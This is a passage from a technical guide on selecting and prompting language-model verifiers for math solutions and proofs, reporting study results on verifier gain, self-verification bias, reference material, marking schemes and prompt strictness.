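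### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues propose verifier gain, a measure that takes the solver into account. It is the precision of accepted solutions minus the solver's unaided accuracy. If a solver keeps writing solutions until the verifier accepts one, with no limit on attempts, its accuracy approaches the verifier's precision. The gain is the improvement in accuracy over taking the solver's first attempt.

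The solver's accuracy is the base rate b, so the formula for precision gives:

gain = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f) − b

This simplifies to:

gain = b(1 − b)(t − f) / (bt + (1 − b)f)

The gain is positive only if the verifier accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. It shrinks toward zero as the solver's accuracy approaches 100 percent, because fewer errors are left to remove.

Take the rejection rates of Qwen2.5-72B from the previous comparison. Assume that it accepts 90 percent of correct solutions from either solver, and that the solvers' own accuracies are 40 and 80 percent:

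| Solver | Assumed accuracy | Wrong solutions accepted | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 32% | 65% | 25 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 83% | 81% | 1 point |

The accepted solutions from the stronger solver are more often correct, but almost none of that improvement is due to the verifier. Even if the verifier accepted every correct solution from Qwen3-32B, the gain would be under 3 points.

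Zhou and colleagues found that verification helps weak and middling solvers most. With GPT-4o as verifier, the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B on one group of mathematics problems shrank from 10.3 to 2.5 points. Neither GPT-4o nor Qwen2.5-7B helped much as verifier when the solver was strong or the problems were very easy or very hard, and switching between them made little difference. If a cheap verifier does as well as an expensive one, it is worth checking that either is better than no verifier.

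Lu and colleagues tested their measure on 144 solver-verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. It predicted the actual improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three. A later section covers its limits as a forecast.

### Checking its own work, its family's and other families'

Developers often release models in families, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3, whose members have similar training but different sizes. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine datasets covering mathematics, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense and factual knowledge. They compared models checking their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family, and solutions from models in other families.

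Verification gave the smallest gains when a model checked its own solutions and the largest when it checked solutions from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong solutions when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's in wording and content.

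This corresponds to a higher m in the simplified verifier above. A model that misreads a problem when solving it will probably misread it again when checking, reach the same wrong answer and accept it.

Lu and colleagues offer another hypothesis for why the strongest models in their study gained almost nothing from checking themselves. These models may already check their work while solving, leaving little for a second pass to find. To test this, the researchers searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", which appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of those from the DeepSeek-R1 family, against 1 to 2 percent for Llama3 and Qwen2.5. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything. If the hypothesis is right, it may also help explain the high rate of false acceptance, because the errors that survive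 the first check are the ones the model is bad at detecting.

Some of the advantage of checking solutions from other model families may come from those solvers being weaker rather than unfamiliar. When a strong model checks other families, many of the solvers are weaker than it is, so their errors are easier to find and their lower accuracy leaves more room for improvement.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these effects, though for questions about medical images rather than mathematics. Six models judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The analysis controlled for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each solver's errors were. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

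The evidence on proofs is less clear. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no sign that models favour their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own proofs with 91 percent accuracy and o3's with 89 percent, while o3 judged its own with 81 percent accuracy and Gemini's with 92 percent. o3's lower accuracy on its own proofs may not reflect leniency, since Gemini also did slightly worse on them and overall accuracy doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

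Small solvers clearly do better with a stronger outside verifier than with themselves as verifier. Agrawal and colleagues took three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and sampled four answers to each problem. A verifier judged the answers when they disagreed. With gpt-oss-120b as verifier, accuracy was 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points higher than with a simple majority vote on the three mathematics sets. When the solver judged the same answers with the same prompt, accuracy was 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points lower than with the majority vote.

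The ratio t / f, the factor by which an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct, shows why. On the first two sets, it was only 1.6 and 1.3 when the solvers judged their own answers, but 47.5 and 11.8 when gpt-oss-120b was the judge. In one case, a solver quoted the condition that a girl earns 4 dollars for each lawn-mowing "after the first 4 times", then approved a solution that counted pay for every mowing. But gpt-oss-120b differs from the solvers in family, size and training, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these matters.

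A model can keep misjudging some of its own solutions however many times it checks them. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B rank 128 of their own attempts at each problem. Repeated checks made the rankings more stable, but some wrong solutions consistently ranked above right ones. On average, even the best method scored 14.3 percentage points below a perfect selector. The study did not include an outside verifier, so we don't know how many of these errors another model would have caught. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that, on all seven benchmarks tested, choosing answers by agreement among models from several families worked better than having DeepSeek-V3.2 judge its own, though that result also reflects the advantage of asking several models.

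These results make a strong model from another family a sensible first choice of verifier. They do not show that every model from another family verifies better than the solver itself, and a weak one could easily be worse.

The task also matters. Lu and colleagues found larger gains for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual questions, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as producing it. Good results in mathematics may therefore not carry over to questions about biology, for example.

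### Training a model to verify its own answers

A model that is good at solving problems may not be good at checking its own answers, but training it to check them might help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small Qwen2.5 models. At each training step, the model wrote several answers to mathematics problems, and a program labelled them by comparing them with known answers. The researchers dropped problems that the model always got wrong and balanced the remaining answers so that half were correct. The model then judged these answers and received a reward for each verdict that matched the label, but none for solving problems.

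They also trained copies of the same models in the usual way, with rewards only for right answers. Then they tested how accurately each version judged solutions written by a different model:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to verify improved verification in all three models, most of all in the smallest. In the largest, training to solve helped almost as much, so the advantage of training to verify may not extend to bigger models. Training to verify also improved solving. Averaged over six benchmarks, the models trained only to verify solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and the 7B model did so using about a quarter as much text.

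Because the labels came from final answers, this training does not teach a model to reject bad reasoning behind a right answer.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Collect solutions from the solver you will actually use, on problems like the ones you will give it, and label them by the standard you need. Include enough right and wrong solutions to estimate t and f separately. Solutions from a weaker solver are easier to collect but will make the verifier look better than it is.

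2. Shortlist a strong model from another family and a cheaper alternative. Add the solver itself, in a fresh conversation, for comparison.

3. Have each model on the shortlist solve the problems. If it usually fails, expect many false rejections. If every model fails, a different verifier may not help much, and it may be better to give the verifier a reference solution or send the work to an expert.

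4. Run every model with the same prompt, and record t and f for easy and hard problems separately. An average can hide a verifier that rejects most correct solutions to the hardest problems.

5. Calculate precision and verifier gain at the base rate you expect in use, not at that of the test sample. Discard any verifier whose gain is close to zero. Among the rest, prefer the highest precision, provided that you can afford the correct solutions it rejects.

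6. If two models perform almost equally well, take the cheaper one. Zhou and colleagues tried this on separate halves of their problems, using balanced accuracy to compare GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B. Where the two scored about the same on the first half, the smaller model lost little on the second. Where GPT-4o scored clearly higher, it also gave clearly better results.

7. Repeat the test when the solver changes or the problems get harder. An upgrade to the solver can raise f even though the verifier and its prompt stay exactly the same.

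## Choosing what the verifier is shown

A verifier needs at least the problem and a proposed answer. Its prompt can also include the reasoning behind that answer, the known answer, a reference solution, a marking scheme or competing solutions. More material usually helps, but some of it causes verifiers to make mistakes.

In blind grading, also called reference-free verification, the verifier gets only the problem and the candidate solution. In full grading, it also gets a model solution and a marking scheme. Solutions to open problems have to be graded blind because no model solution exists.

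### The final answer or the whole solution

A verifier that sees only a final answer usually has to solve the problem itself, unless it can test the answer directly, for example by substituting a root into an equation. On hard problems it will often fail and reject correct answers. But it can't be misled by a solution's argument, as Qwen2.5-72B was when it repeated the false premise in the problem about two primes.

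If accepting a solution is supposed to mean that its steps are correct, the verifier has to see the reasoning, and it probably needs to see all of it at once. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro check solutions to hard problems from the MATH dataset. Checking pieces of each solution in separate conversations raised the share of correct solutions it rejected from 14 to 19 percent, and the share of wrong solutions it accepted from 17 to 23 percent.

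### A known answer

If the prompt includes the known answer, the verifier can compare it with the solution's answer and ignore the reasoning. For the simplified verifier of the previous section, which solves the problem and compares answers, this is like setting s, its chance of solving the problem, to 1. Then t is 1 and f is 0, if solutions are judged only by their final answers.

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers with and without the known answer on 19 hard competition problems with integer answers. Half of the candidate solutions to each problem had the right answer, so accepting at random would give a precision of 50 percent. Showing Qwen3-30B-A3 the known answer raised its precision from 60.4 to 92.3 percent and the share of right-answer solutions it accepted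 from 67 to 77 percent. These figures imply that its false acceptance rate fell from about 44 percent to 7 percent. For the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, precision rose from 86.2 to 99.6 percent.

Even when shown the correct answer, Qwen3-30B-A3 rejected 23 percent of the solutions that reached it, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 51 percent. The models were evidently doing more than comparing answers. Some of those rejections may have been justified, since the solutions were labeled only on their final answers.

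The danger is that a matching answer can hide bad reasoning, as it did with the two cancelling sign errors.

If only the answer matters, a program can make the comparison instead of a language model. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, compared the two approaches. Their program extracts the final answer from a marked box and uses algebra software to test whether it equals the reference answer. In an audit of 400 responses, they gave the same reference answers to a small judge model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They later repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 on 997 responses:

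| Judge | Both accept | Both reject | Only the judge accepts | Only the program accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 217 | 124 | 59 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 167 | 702 | 127 | 1 |

Nearly all the disagreements are in the same direction, but the counts don't show which side was wrong. For GPT-5.5, one of the researchers examined 40 of the 127 disagreements without seeing either verdict and could settle 34. In 18, the answer was correct but the program could not read or match it. In six, the reference answer was defective, and in the other ten, the judge accepted a response it should have rejected. When the results are weighted to represent all 127, the program or the reference was at fault in about 68 percent of cases and the judge in 32 percent.

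The program therefore tends to reject correct answers, as Gupta and Joshi's survey also found, while the judge tends to accept bad responses. When the program could not parse an answer, it or the reference was wrong in 21 of 22 settled cases. When the response had no boxed answer, the judge was wrong in eight of nine, each time because it had credited a response that stopped before reaching an answer. A sensible arrangement would be to let the program decide first, use a judge only for answers the program cannot parse, and reject responses that never give an answer.

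Reference answers need checking too. Wang and colleagues found ten defective reference answers in their set of 354 problems, and they did not check every answer. Several were garbled or cut short, and one omitted the second of two solutions. Another gave 4,884 as the largest palindrome of a certain kind, when the right answer was 49,894.

Models may trust errors in the material they are shown. On one problem, two solvers received a list of intermediate answers, some of them wrong. Qwen3-8B followed the list and failed all eight attempts. The larger gpt-oss-20b found a contradiction in the list in several attempts and reached the correct answer in seven of eight. These models were solving rather than verifying, but a verifier given a wrong reference could fail in the same way.

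### A model solution or a marking scheme

Many proof problems have no final answer to compare, so the most useful reference may be a full solution or a marking scheme. A reference solution shows the verifier one approach that works and which steps are difficult. However, the verifier may then reject a valid proof that takes a different approach, or accept a flawed one because it resembles the reference.

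A marking scheme assigns points to each part of a solution. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problem that asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that is not real. The scheme awards 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial cannot have all its roots real and distinct. A solution with a flawed proof of that last fact can earn at most 5 of the 7 points.

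Ma and colleagues tested how much each kind of material helps. They collected 435 proofs that three models had written for 145 competition problems, and experts graded them from 0 to 7 with the help of a marking scheme for each problem. Six models then graded the same proofs with different inputs. The table shows how far their grades were from the experts', on average, in points:

| Grader | No reference material | Model solution | Marking scheme | Both |
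|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme made o3 more accurate and the other five models slightly less accurate.

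Reference material mainly helped o3 judge how much progress a proof had made. Without it, o3 overrated proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points, and gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than it did with the material. If a verifier only has to accept or reject proofs, overrating weak ones matters only when it lifts them over the cut-off.

Marking schemes can also mislead a grader. Ma and colleagues' best grader had both a marking scheme and a model solution. When they read proofs it had misjudged, they found that it often gave too many points to proofs that followed the scheme's structure, even when central claims were false.

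Mahdavi and colleagues tested marking schemes with binary verdicts. They used 204 proofs from three 2025 competitions and 429 proofs from Ma and colleagues' dataset, where they counted grades of 6 and 7 as correct:

| Verifier | Proofs | Precision without scheme | Precision with scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3 | 2025 competitions | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3 | Ma and colleagues' dataset | 39.2% | 60.8% |
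| GPT-OSS-120B | 2025 competitions | 46.3% | 44.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Ma and colleagues' dataset | 73.6% | 80.0% |

On the 2025 competitions, the scheme hardly changed either model's judgement of proofs, whereas a known answer had a large effect. Rewording the prompt without adding a scheme raised Qwen's precision on these proofs to 57.6 percent. The scheme was much more useful on Ma and colleagues' dataset, where it led Qwen to accept about 60 percent fewer wrong proofs, though also slightly fewer correct ones.

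Neither a stronger model nor a correct reference solution guarantees that a verifier will find the error in a proof. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs that GPT-OSS had written for two of the hardest problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven, even though it was much stronger than GPT-OSS. Adding a correct solution to the prompt did not fix this.

### Why the studies disagree about reference material

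Ospanov and colleagues found a much smaller benefit than Ma and colleagues had. They measured agreement with human grades using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises large differences more heavily. The full setting raised agreement by an average of only 0.06, and several models did better blind. The table gives averages over repeated single attempts for six of the models. The last two columns show how many points too many each model gave, on average:

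| Grader | Agreement, full | Agreement, blind | Excess points, full | Excess points, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 1.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

The models that did worse in the full setting also graded far more generously there. Ospanov and colleagues think the marking scheme led weaker graders to award most of the points on each line.

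Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different kinds of proof tested. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in correct reference solutions. The resulting proofs closely resemble the reference solution and seem to satisfy every line of the marking scheme, so a grader that relies on resemblance will score them too highly. Ma and colleagues used proofs written by models. Many of these fell far short of a solution, and a marking scheme makes missing parts easy to see.

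Ospanov and colleagues' results on Ma and colleagues' dataset support this explanation. In the blind setting, Qwen3.5-27B's agreement on that dataset was 0.49, close to its 0.45 on the planted errors. With the reference material, agreement rose to 0.80 on Ma and colleagues' proofs but fell to 0.29 on the planted errors. The model's settings may have differed between the two tests, but the contrast is large.

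The source of the marking scheme matters too. In Ma and colleagues' main test, the models graded with the same schemes as the experts, which showed how those experts would divide the points. With newly generated schemes, o3's grades moved further from the experts'. A scheme written for a new problem will therefore probably help less than the main results suggest. The source of the scheme cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the human grades in Ospanov and colleagues' test also followed the schemes that the models were given.

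The type of verdict also matters, because a marking scheme is most useful for awarding partial credit and much of it is irrelevant to a verifier that only has to accept or reject. But Mahdavi and colleagues found that a scheme clearly helped with binary verdicts on Ma and colleagues' proofs, so the type of verdict probably matters less than which proofs are being judged.

Testing a verifier with and without the reference material, on the solutions it will have to judge, shows whether the material helps. If the material makes the verifier accept more wrong solutions, it is better to leave it out or use a stronger model.

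### Rewriting the candidate first

Models often mix claims, calculations and revisions in one long stream of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues had the verifier rewrite each candidate as a theorem, supporting lemmas (smaller claims that help prove the theorem) and proofs before looking for errors.

For the problem x² = 2x again, a candidate solution might include the step "divide by x, so x = 2", where the error is easy to miss. Rewritten as a lemma, the step becomes "every real number x with x² = 2x equals 2", and trying x = 0 immediately shows that this is false.

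The researchers tested prompts with and without the rewriting step on 1,080 solutions to 54 MATH problems and 120 solutions to six problems from the AIME, an American competition:

| Problems | Error | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | False rejection | 16% | 14% |
| MATH | False acceptance | 18% | 17% |
| AIME | False rejection | 11% | 7% |
| AIME | False acceptance | 12% | 7% |

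Rewriting reduced both kinds of error, but only slightly on MATH. Six AIME problems are too few to show that it helps more on harder problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an old model, and current models may already restructure a solution in their own reasoning before judging it.

A verifier that rewrites a solution may also repair it. In the example, it could state the lemma for nonzero x and add the missing case x = 0. Its verdict would then apply to its own version, not the candidate's. Asking it to quote the original wording beside each lemma would make such changes easier to notice.

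### Comparing rival candidates

If two candidates reach different answers, at least one of them is wrong, and the point where they diverge is a good place to look for the error. In Zhao and colleagues' system, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and scored them one at a time. When the leading candidates had similar scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, found where they diverged and decided which was right at each point. It repeated every comparison 100 times. The table shows how many problems the system solved:

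| Problems | Scoring only | Scoring and comparing |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (500) | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 (15) | 7 | 8 |

On MATH, choosing the most common answer solved 460 problems and scoring alone solved slightly fewer, so the comparisons provided all the improvement. These results come from a single run.

Comparing candidates is not always more accurate than judging them separately. Zhao and colleagues gave five other models difficult pairs of one right and one wrong solution. When the models judged each solution alone, their balanced accuracy ranged from 54 to 84 percent. When they saw both and had to pick the right one, only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking clearly improved, from 66 to 80 percent. GPT-4o fell from 54 to 43 percent, which is worse than guessing.

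For proofs, the evidence is mixed on whether the verifier should score each one separately or compare them. Ma and colleagues had o3 choose the best of up to 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Scoring each proof with a marking scheme and a reference solution, and taking the median of five scores, worked better than comparing proofs in pairs. With other models and a second set of proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues found that neither method was consistently better.

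A comparison also picks a winner even when every candidate is wrong. Only 14 of those 29 problems had a correct proof among the 16, counting grades of 6 and 7 as correct. On the other 15, even a perfect comparison would choose a flawed proof, so the winner needs a separate check. Comparing can also miss an error that the candidates share, because they do not differ there.

### Training solvers to write checkable solutions

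Another option is to train the solver to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check, for example through a prover–verifier game. A prover learns to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, while a "sneaky" prover learns to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. The verifier learns to tell them apart, and training alternates between the provers and the verifier. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting the first prover's solution whenever its answer is correct and rejecting any solution with a wrong answer.

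This training can make the solver less accurate, an effect known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kirchner and colleagues in which a model trained this way solved 60 percent of grade-school mathematics problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80 percent.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. They first trained a solver only to get the right answer. They then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that convinces the verifier, with a penalty for changing the answer. When the solver's answer was wrong, they reversed the reward for convincing the verifier, so that the translator would not learn to make wrong answers persuasive. They compared the methods on 1,024 grade-school problems:

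| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |
| Solver with a separate translator | 56.9% |

The separate translator avoided almost all of the loss. But the comparison may exaggerate that loss, because the single model had to write its final solution without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score.

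It is less clear how much easier the translated solutions are to check. They became shorter and more structured, and in the second round the sneaky translator took longer to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations more easily. They also used small models (Llama-2-7B as solver and translator, and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier) on easy problems. Finally, the translator only has to preserve the answer, so it can replace the solver's argument with a different one. Accepting the translation therefore does not show that the original reasoning was sound.

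## Writing the instructions

A verifier's prompt has to explain how to read a solution and how serious a fault must be for the verifier to reject the solution. The wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Mahdavi and colleagues raised a single model's precision on one set of competition proofs from 18 to 58 percent by changing only the prompt.

### Five kinds of prompt

A minimal prompt gives the verifier a standard but doesn't specify how closely to read or which gaps matter. The one that Naik and colleagues tested requires only that a solution be logically sound and reach the right answer. With such a prompt, the verifier often just follows the argument and accepts it. Of the dozen prompts they tried with GPT-OSS-120B on 1,000 proofs, this one let through the largest share of wrong proofs.

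A rubric-based prompt adds a list of faults and how serious each one is. The list applies to any problem, whereas a marking scheme covers only one. The OPC prompt, from a collection of graded proofs called the Open Proof Corpus, tells the verifier to accept any solution that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. It lists slips that lose about a point, such as a miscalculation that is easy to fix, and faults that make a proof fail, such as generalising from a pattern without proving it. The verifier looks for flaws and then weighs them, so a nearly complete proof can pass. The prompt also quotes the instructions given to the solver, which forbid skipping steps. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* uses a very similar prompt with GPT-5.4.

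Step-by-step prompts have the verifier go through the solution in order and comment on each part. In one version by Naik and colleagues, the verifier quotes a few sentences, analyses them and repeats this until the end. This makes it harder for the verifier to skim, but it may flag a line that a later passage justifies.

The strictest well-known verifier prompt, which Mahdavi and colleagues call GIMO, is from Huang and Yang's *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025). The verifier sorts every problem it finds into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps. It skips any steps that depend on a critical error, but when it finds a gap, it assumes the claim is true and checks the rest. It must act as a "verifier, NOT a solver" and leave gaps unfilled. A solution counts as correct only if every step is rigorously justified,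 so a single gap is enough to reject it.

A prompt that is sceptical by default has the verifier start by assuming that the solution is wrong. Under Naik and colleagues' Extreme Skeptic prompt, the verifier must reject a proof if it has any doubt about any step, "however obvious it seems", so a doubt about a routine step counts as much as a demonstrated error. Under a softer version in their final set, the verifier must still try hard to find a flaw, but it should look for "real flaws, not nitpicks" and accept the proof if it finds none.

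A repair-based prompt tells the verifier to try to fix the proof and to reject it if the fix is not trivial. This makes use of verifiers' tendency to fill gaps in the proofs they are judging. In one of Naik and colleagues' examples, GPT-OSS-120B with the minimal prompt invented a missing justification and accepted the proof. With the repair prompt, it had to list the changes the proof needed, and it found that the proof had left out cases. GIMO counters the same tendency by forbidding repairs.

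Asking a verifier to repair solutions as well as judge them may make it reject more correct ones. Jin and Chen found that models misjudged correct code more often when the prompt required explanations and fixes (cited in Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026, *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*).

### Why the same prompt helped one model and hurt another

Mahdavi and colleagues compared the GIMO and OPC prompts with General Summary, a general-purpose prompt that tells the verifier to review each step and stop at the first error. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B judge each solution five times and took the majority verdict. They used the same 204 competition proofs and final-answer solutions as in their tests of reference material. Recall is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepted.

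| Prompt | Proofs: precision | Proofs: recall | Final answers: precision | Final answers: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Summary | 18.3% | 99.9% | 58.2% | 74.9% |
| OPC | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| GIMO | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |

On proofs, GIMO looks like the clear winner: it tripled the precision of General Summary and lost only 13 points of recall. On final answers, it rejected five out of six solutions with the right answer, for a gain of less than 7 points in precision. (Some of those solutions may have had bad reasoning.)

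In April 2026, Naik and colleagues tested the GIMO prompt against two others and found that it did worst. It lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2, with high reasoning effort, by 27.3 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected, so unless GIMO also made the model accept more wrong proofs, the share of correct proofs it accepted must have fallen by at least 54.6 points.

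These results conflict much less once we know how lenient each model was to begin with. Mahdavi and colleagues do not report false acceptance rates, but we can estimate them. Rearranging the formula for precision gives:

f = t × b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision

The base rate b was at most about one in six. With another of their prompts, Qwen accepted practically every correct proof at a precision of 16.7 percent, and a verifier that accepts every correct proof can't have a precision below the base rate. Taking b as one in six gives these estimates for the competition proofs:

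| Verifier | Prompt | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3 | General Summary | 99.9% | 89% | 55% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3 | OPC | 100.0% | 67% | 66% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3 | GIMO | 87.1% | 13% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General Summary | 95.5% | 27% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OPC | 99.2% | 23% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GIMO | 45.1% | 1% | 72% |

With General Summary, Qwen accepted almost every proof, so a stricter prompt could improve its judgments a lot. GPT-OSS-120B already rejected about three quarters of the wrong proofs. GIMO made it reject nearly all the rest, but also more than half of the correct ones. A stricter prompt could help GPT-5.2 even less. On the largest dataset that Naik and colleagues used, it accepted only 5 percent of wrong proofs, so removing every false acceptance would have added 2.5 points to its balanced accuracy.

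The base rate and the choice of metric partly hide this loss of correct proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues summarise precision and recall with the F1 score, their harmonic mean. For GPT-OSS-120B on these proofs, F1 is nearly the same with OPC (63.1) and GIMO (60.9), but balanced accuracy differs by about 16 points. When five candidates in six are wrong, rejecting more of the wrong ones raises precision enough to offset the lost correct proofs in the F1 score. With the same acceptance rates and a base rate of one half, GIMO would raise precision from 81 to 99 percent, instead of from 46 to 94, and would still lose more than half of the correct proofs.

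GIMO's strictness seems more likely to come mainly from its rule that any gap is grounds for rejection than from its step-by-step procedure. Naik and colleagues suggest that the procedure makes models miss how the whole proof fits together. This may contribute, but General Summary also goes step by step, and it was the most lenient of the three prompts with Qwen.

That rule made sense for the system GIMO came from. Huang and Yang used the verifier's reports to improve a solution over several rounds. A separate review could delete mistaken objections, and the solver could answer them by making its argument clearer, so a false rejection usually led to only one more revision. Huang and Yang noticed that their verifier sometimes reported gaps that no mathematician would consider gaps. If the verifier's verdict is final, any such objection can cause a correct proof to be rejected.

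### Being stricter and finding more errors

A prompt can reduce false acceptances by making the verifier reject more readily or by helping it find errors. Take two steps that a solution might leave unexplained:

- The number is divisible by 2 and by 3, so it is divisible by 6.
- The number is divisible by 4 and by 6, so it is divisible by 24.

The inference about 6 is valid, but the one about 24 is not, since 12 is a counterexample. A verifier told to reject any unexplained step rejects both. If it is told to try small numbers instead, it can find the counterexample and reject the false step while accepting the valid one.

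Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make yes-or-no judgements, measures these two effects separately. The threshold is how much evidence of a fault the verifier needs before it rejects. Discrimination is how well it tells correct solutions from wrong ones, and the usual measure is:

d′ = z(t) − z(f)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Changing the threshold moves t and f in the same direction and leaves d′ unchanged. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) argues that threshold and discrimination are different problems that need different remedies.

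The table below shows how each kind of change would affect the example verifier from the first section, which accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 15 percent of wrong ones. The last column assumes a base rate of 5 percent.

| Verifier | t | f | d′ | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 15% | 2.3 | 87.5% | 24% |
| More lenient | 97% | 33% | 2.3 | 82% | 13% |
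| Stricter | 70% | 4% | 2.3 | 83% | 50% |
| Better at finding errors | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 92.5% | 49% |

The last two verifiers are almost equally precise, but the stricter one rejects three times as many correct solutions. It might still be a good choice if correct solutions are plentiful and false acceptances cause serious problems, but it would be a bad one if only a few candidates are correct and losing one matters.

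On final answers, GIMO seems only to have made Qwen stricter. Half of those solutions had the right answer, so the table of precision and recall implies that Qwen accepted 54 percent of wrong answers with General Summary, 44 percent with OPC and 8 percent with GIMO. The corresponding values of d′, which measures how well Qwen separated right answers from wrong ones, are about 0.58, 0.60 and 0.36. GIMO didn't make Qwen's responses longer either. On the competition proofs, they averaged about 8,500 tokens (pieces of words) with both GIMO and General Summary.

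Telling a model to be critical has similarly uneven effects. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, tested a prompt that tells the verifier to be "as critical as possible" and to redo calculations. Their main test was ProcessBench, where the verifier has to find the first wrong step. On its MATH problems, the prompt had very different effects on two models:

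| Verifier | Prompt | Correct solutions accepted | First errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | basic | 84.2% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | critical | 58.4% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | basic | 83.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | critical | 85.0% | 66.8% |

The small model mainly became stricter, while the larger one improved in both respects. The test does not show whether the larger model improved because it was told to be critical or because it was told to recalculate.

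The prompt also did not transfer to the olympiad-level solutions of *Hard2Verify*, where it failed to improve the thinking version of Qwen3-8B, so the researchers switched to a different prompt for that benchmark. With the new prompt, the model located 18.0 percent of first errors instead of 12.8 percent, but accepted 78.6 percent of correct solutions instead of 94.0 percent.

Changing the prompt can have just as inconsistent effects outside mathematics. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models compare responses with known answers in several sciences. Replacing one prompt with another raised GPT-oss-20b's accuracy from 70.3 to 78.1 percent on one benchmark and lowered it from 85.9 to 79.5 percent on another.

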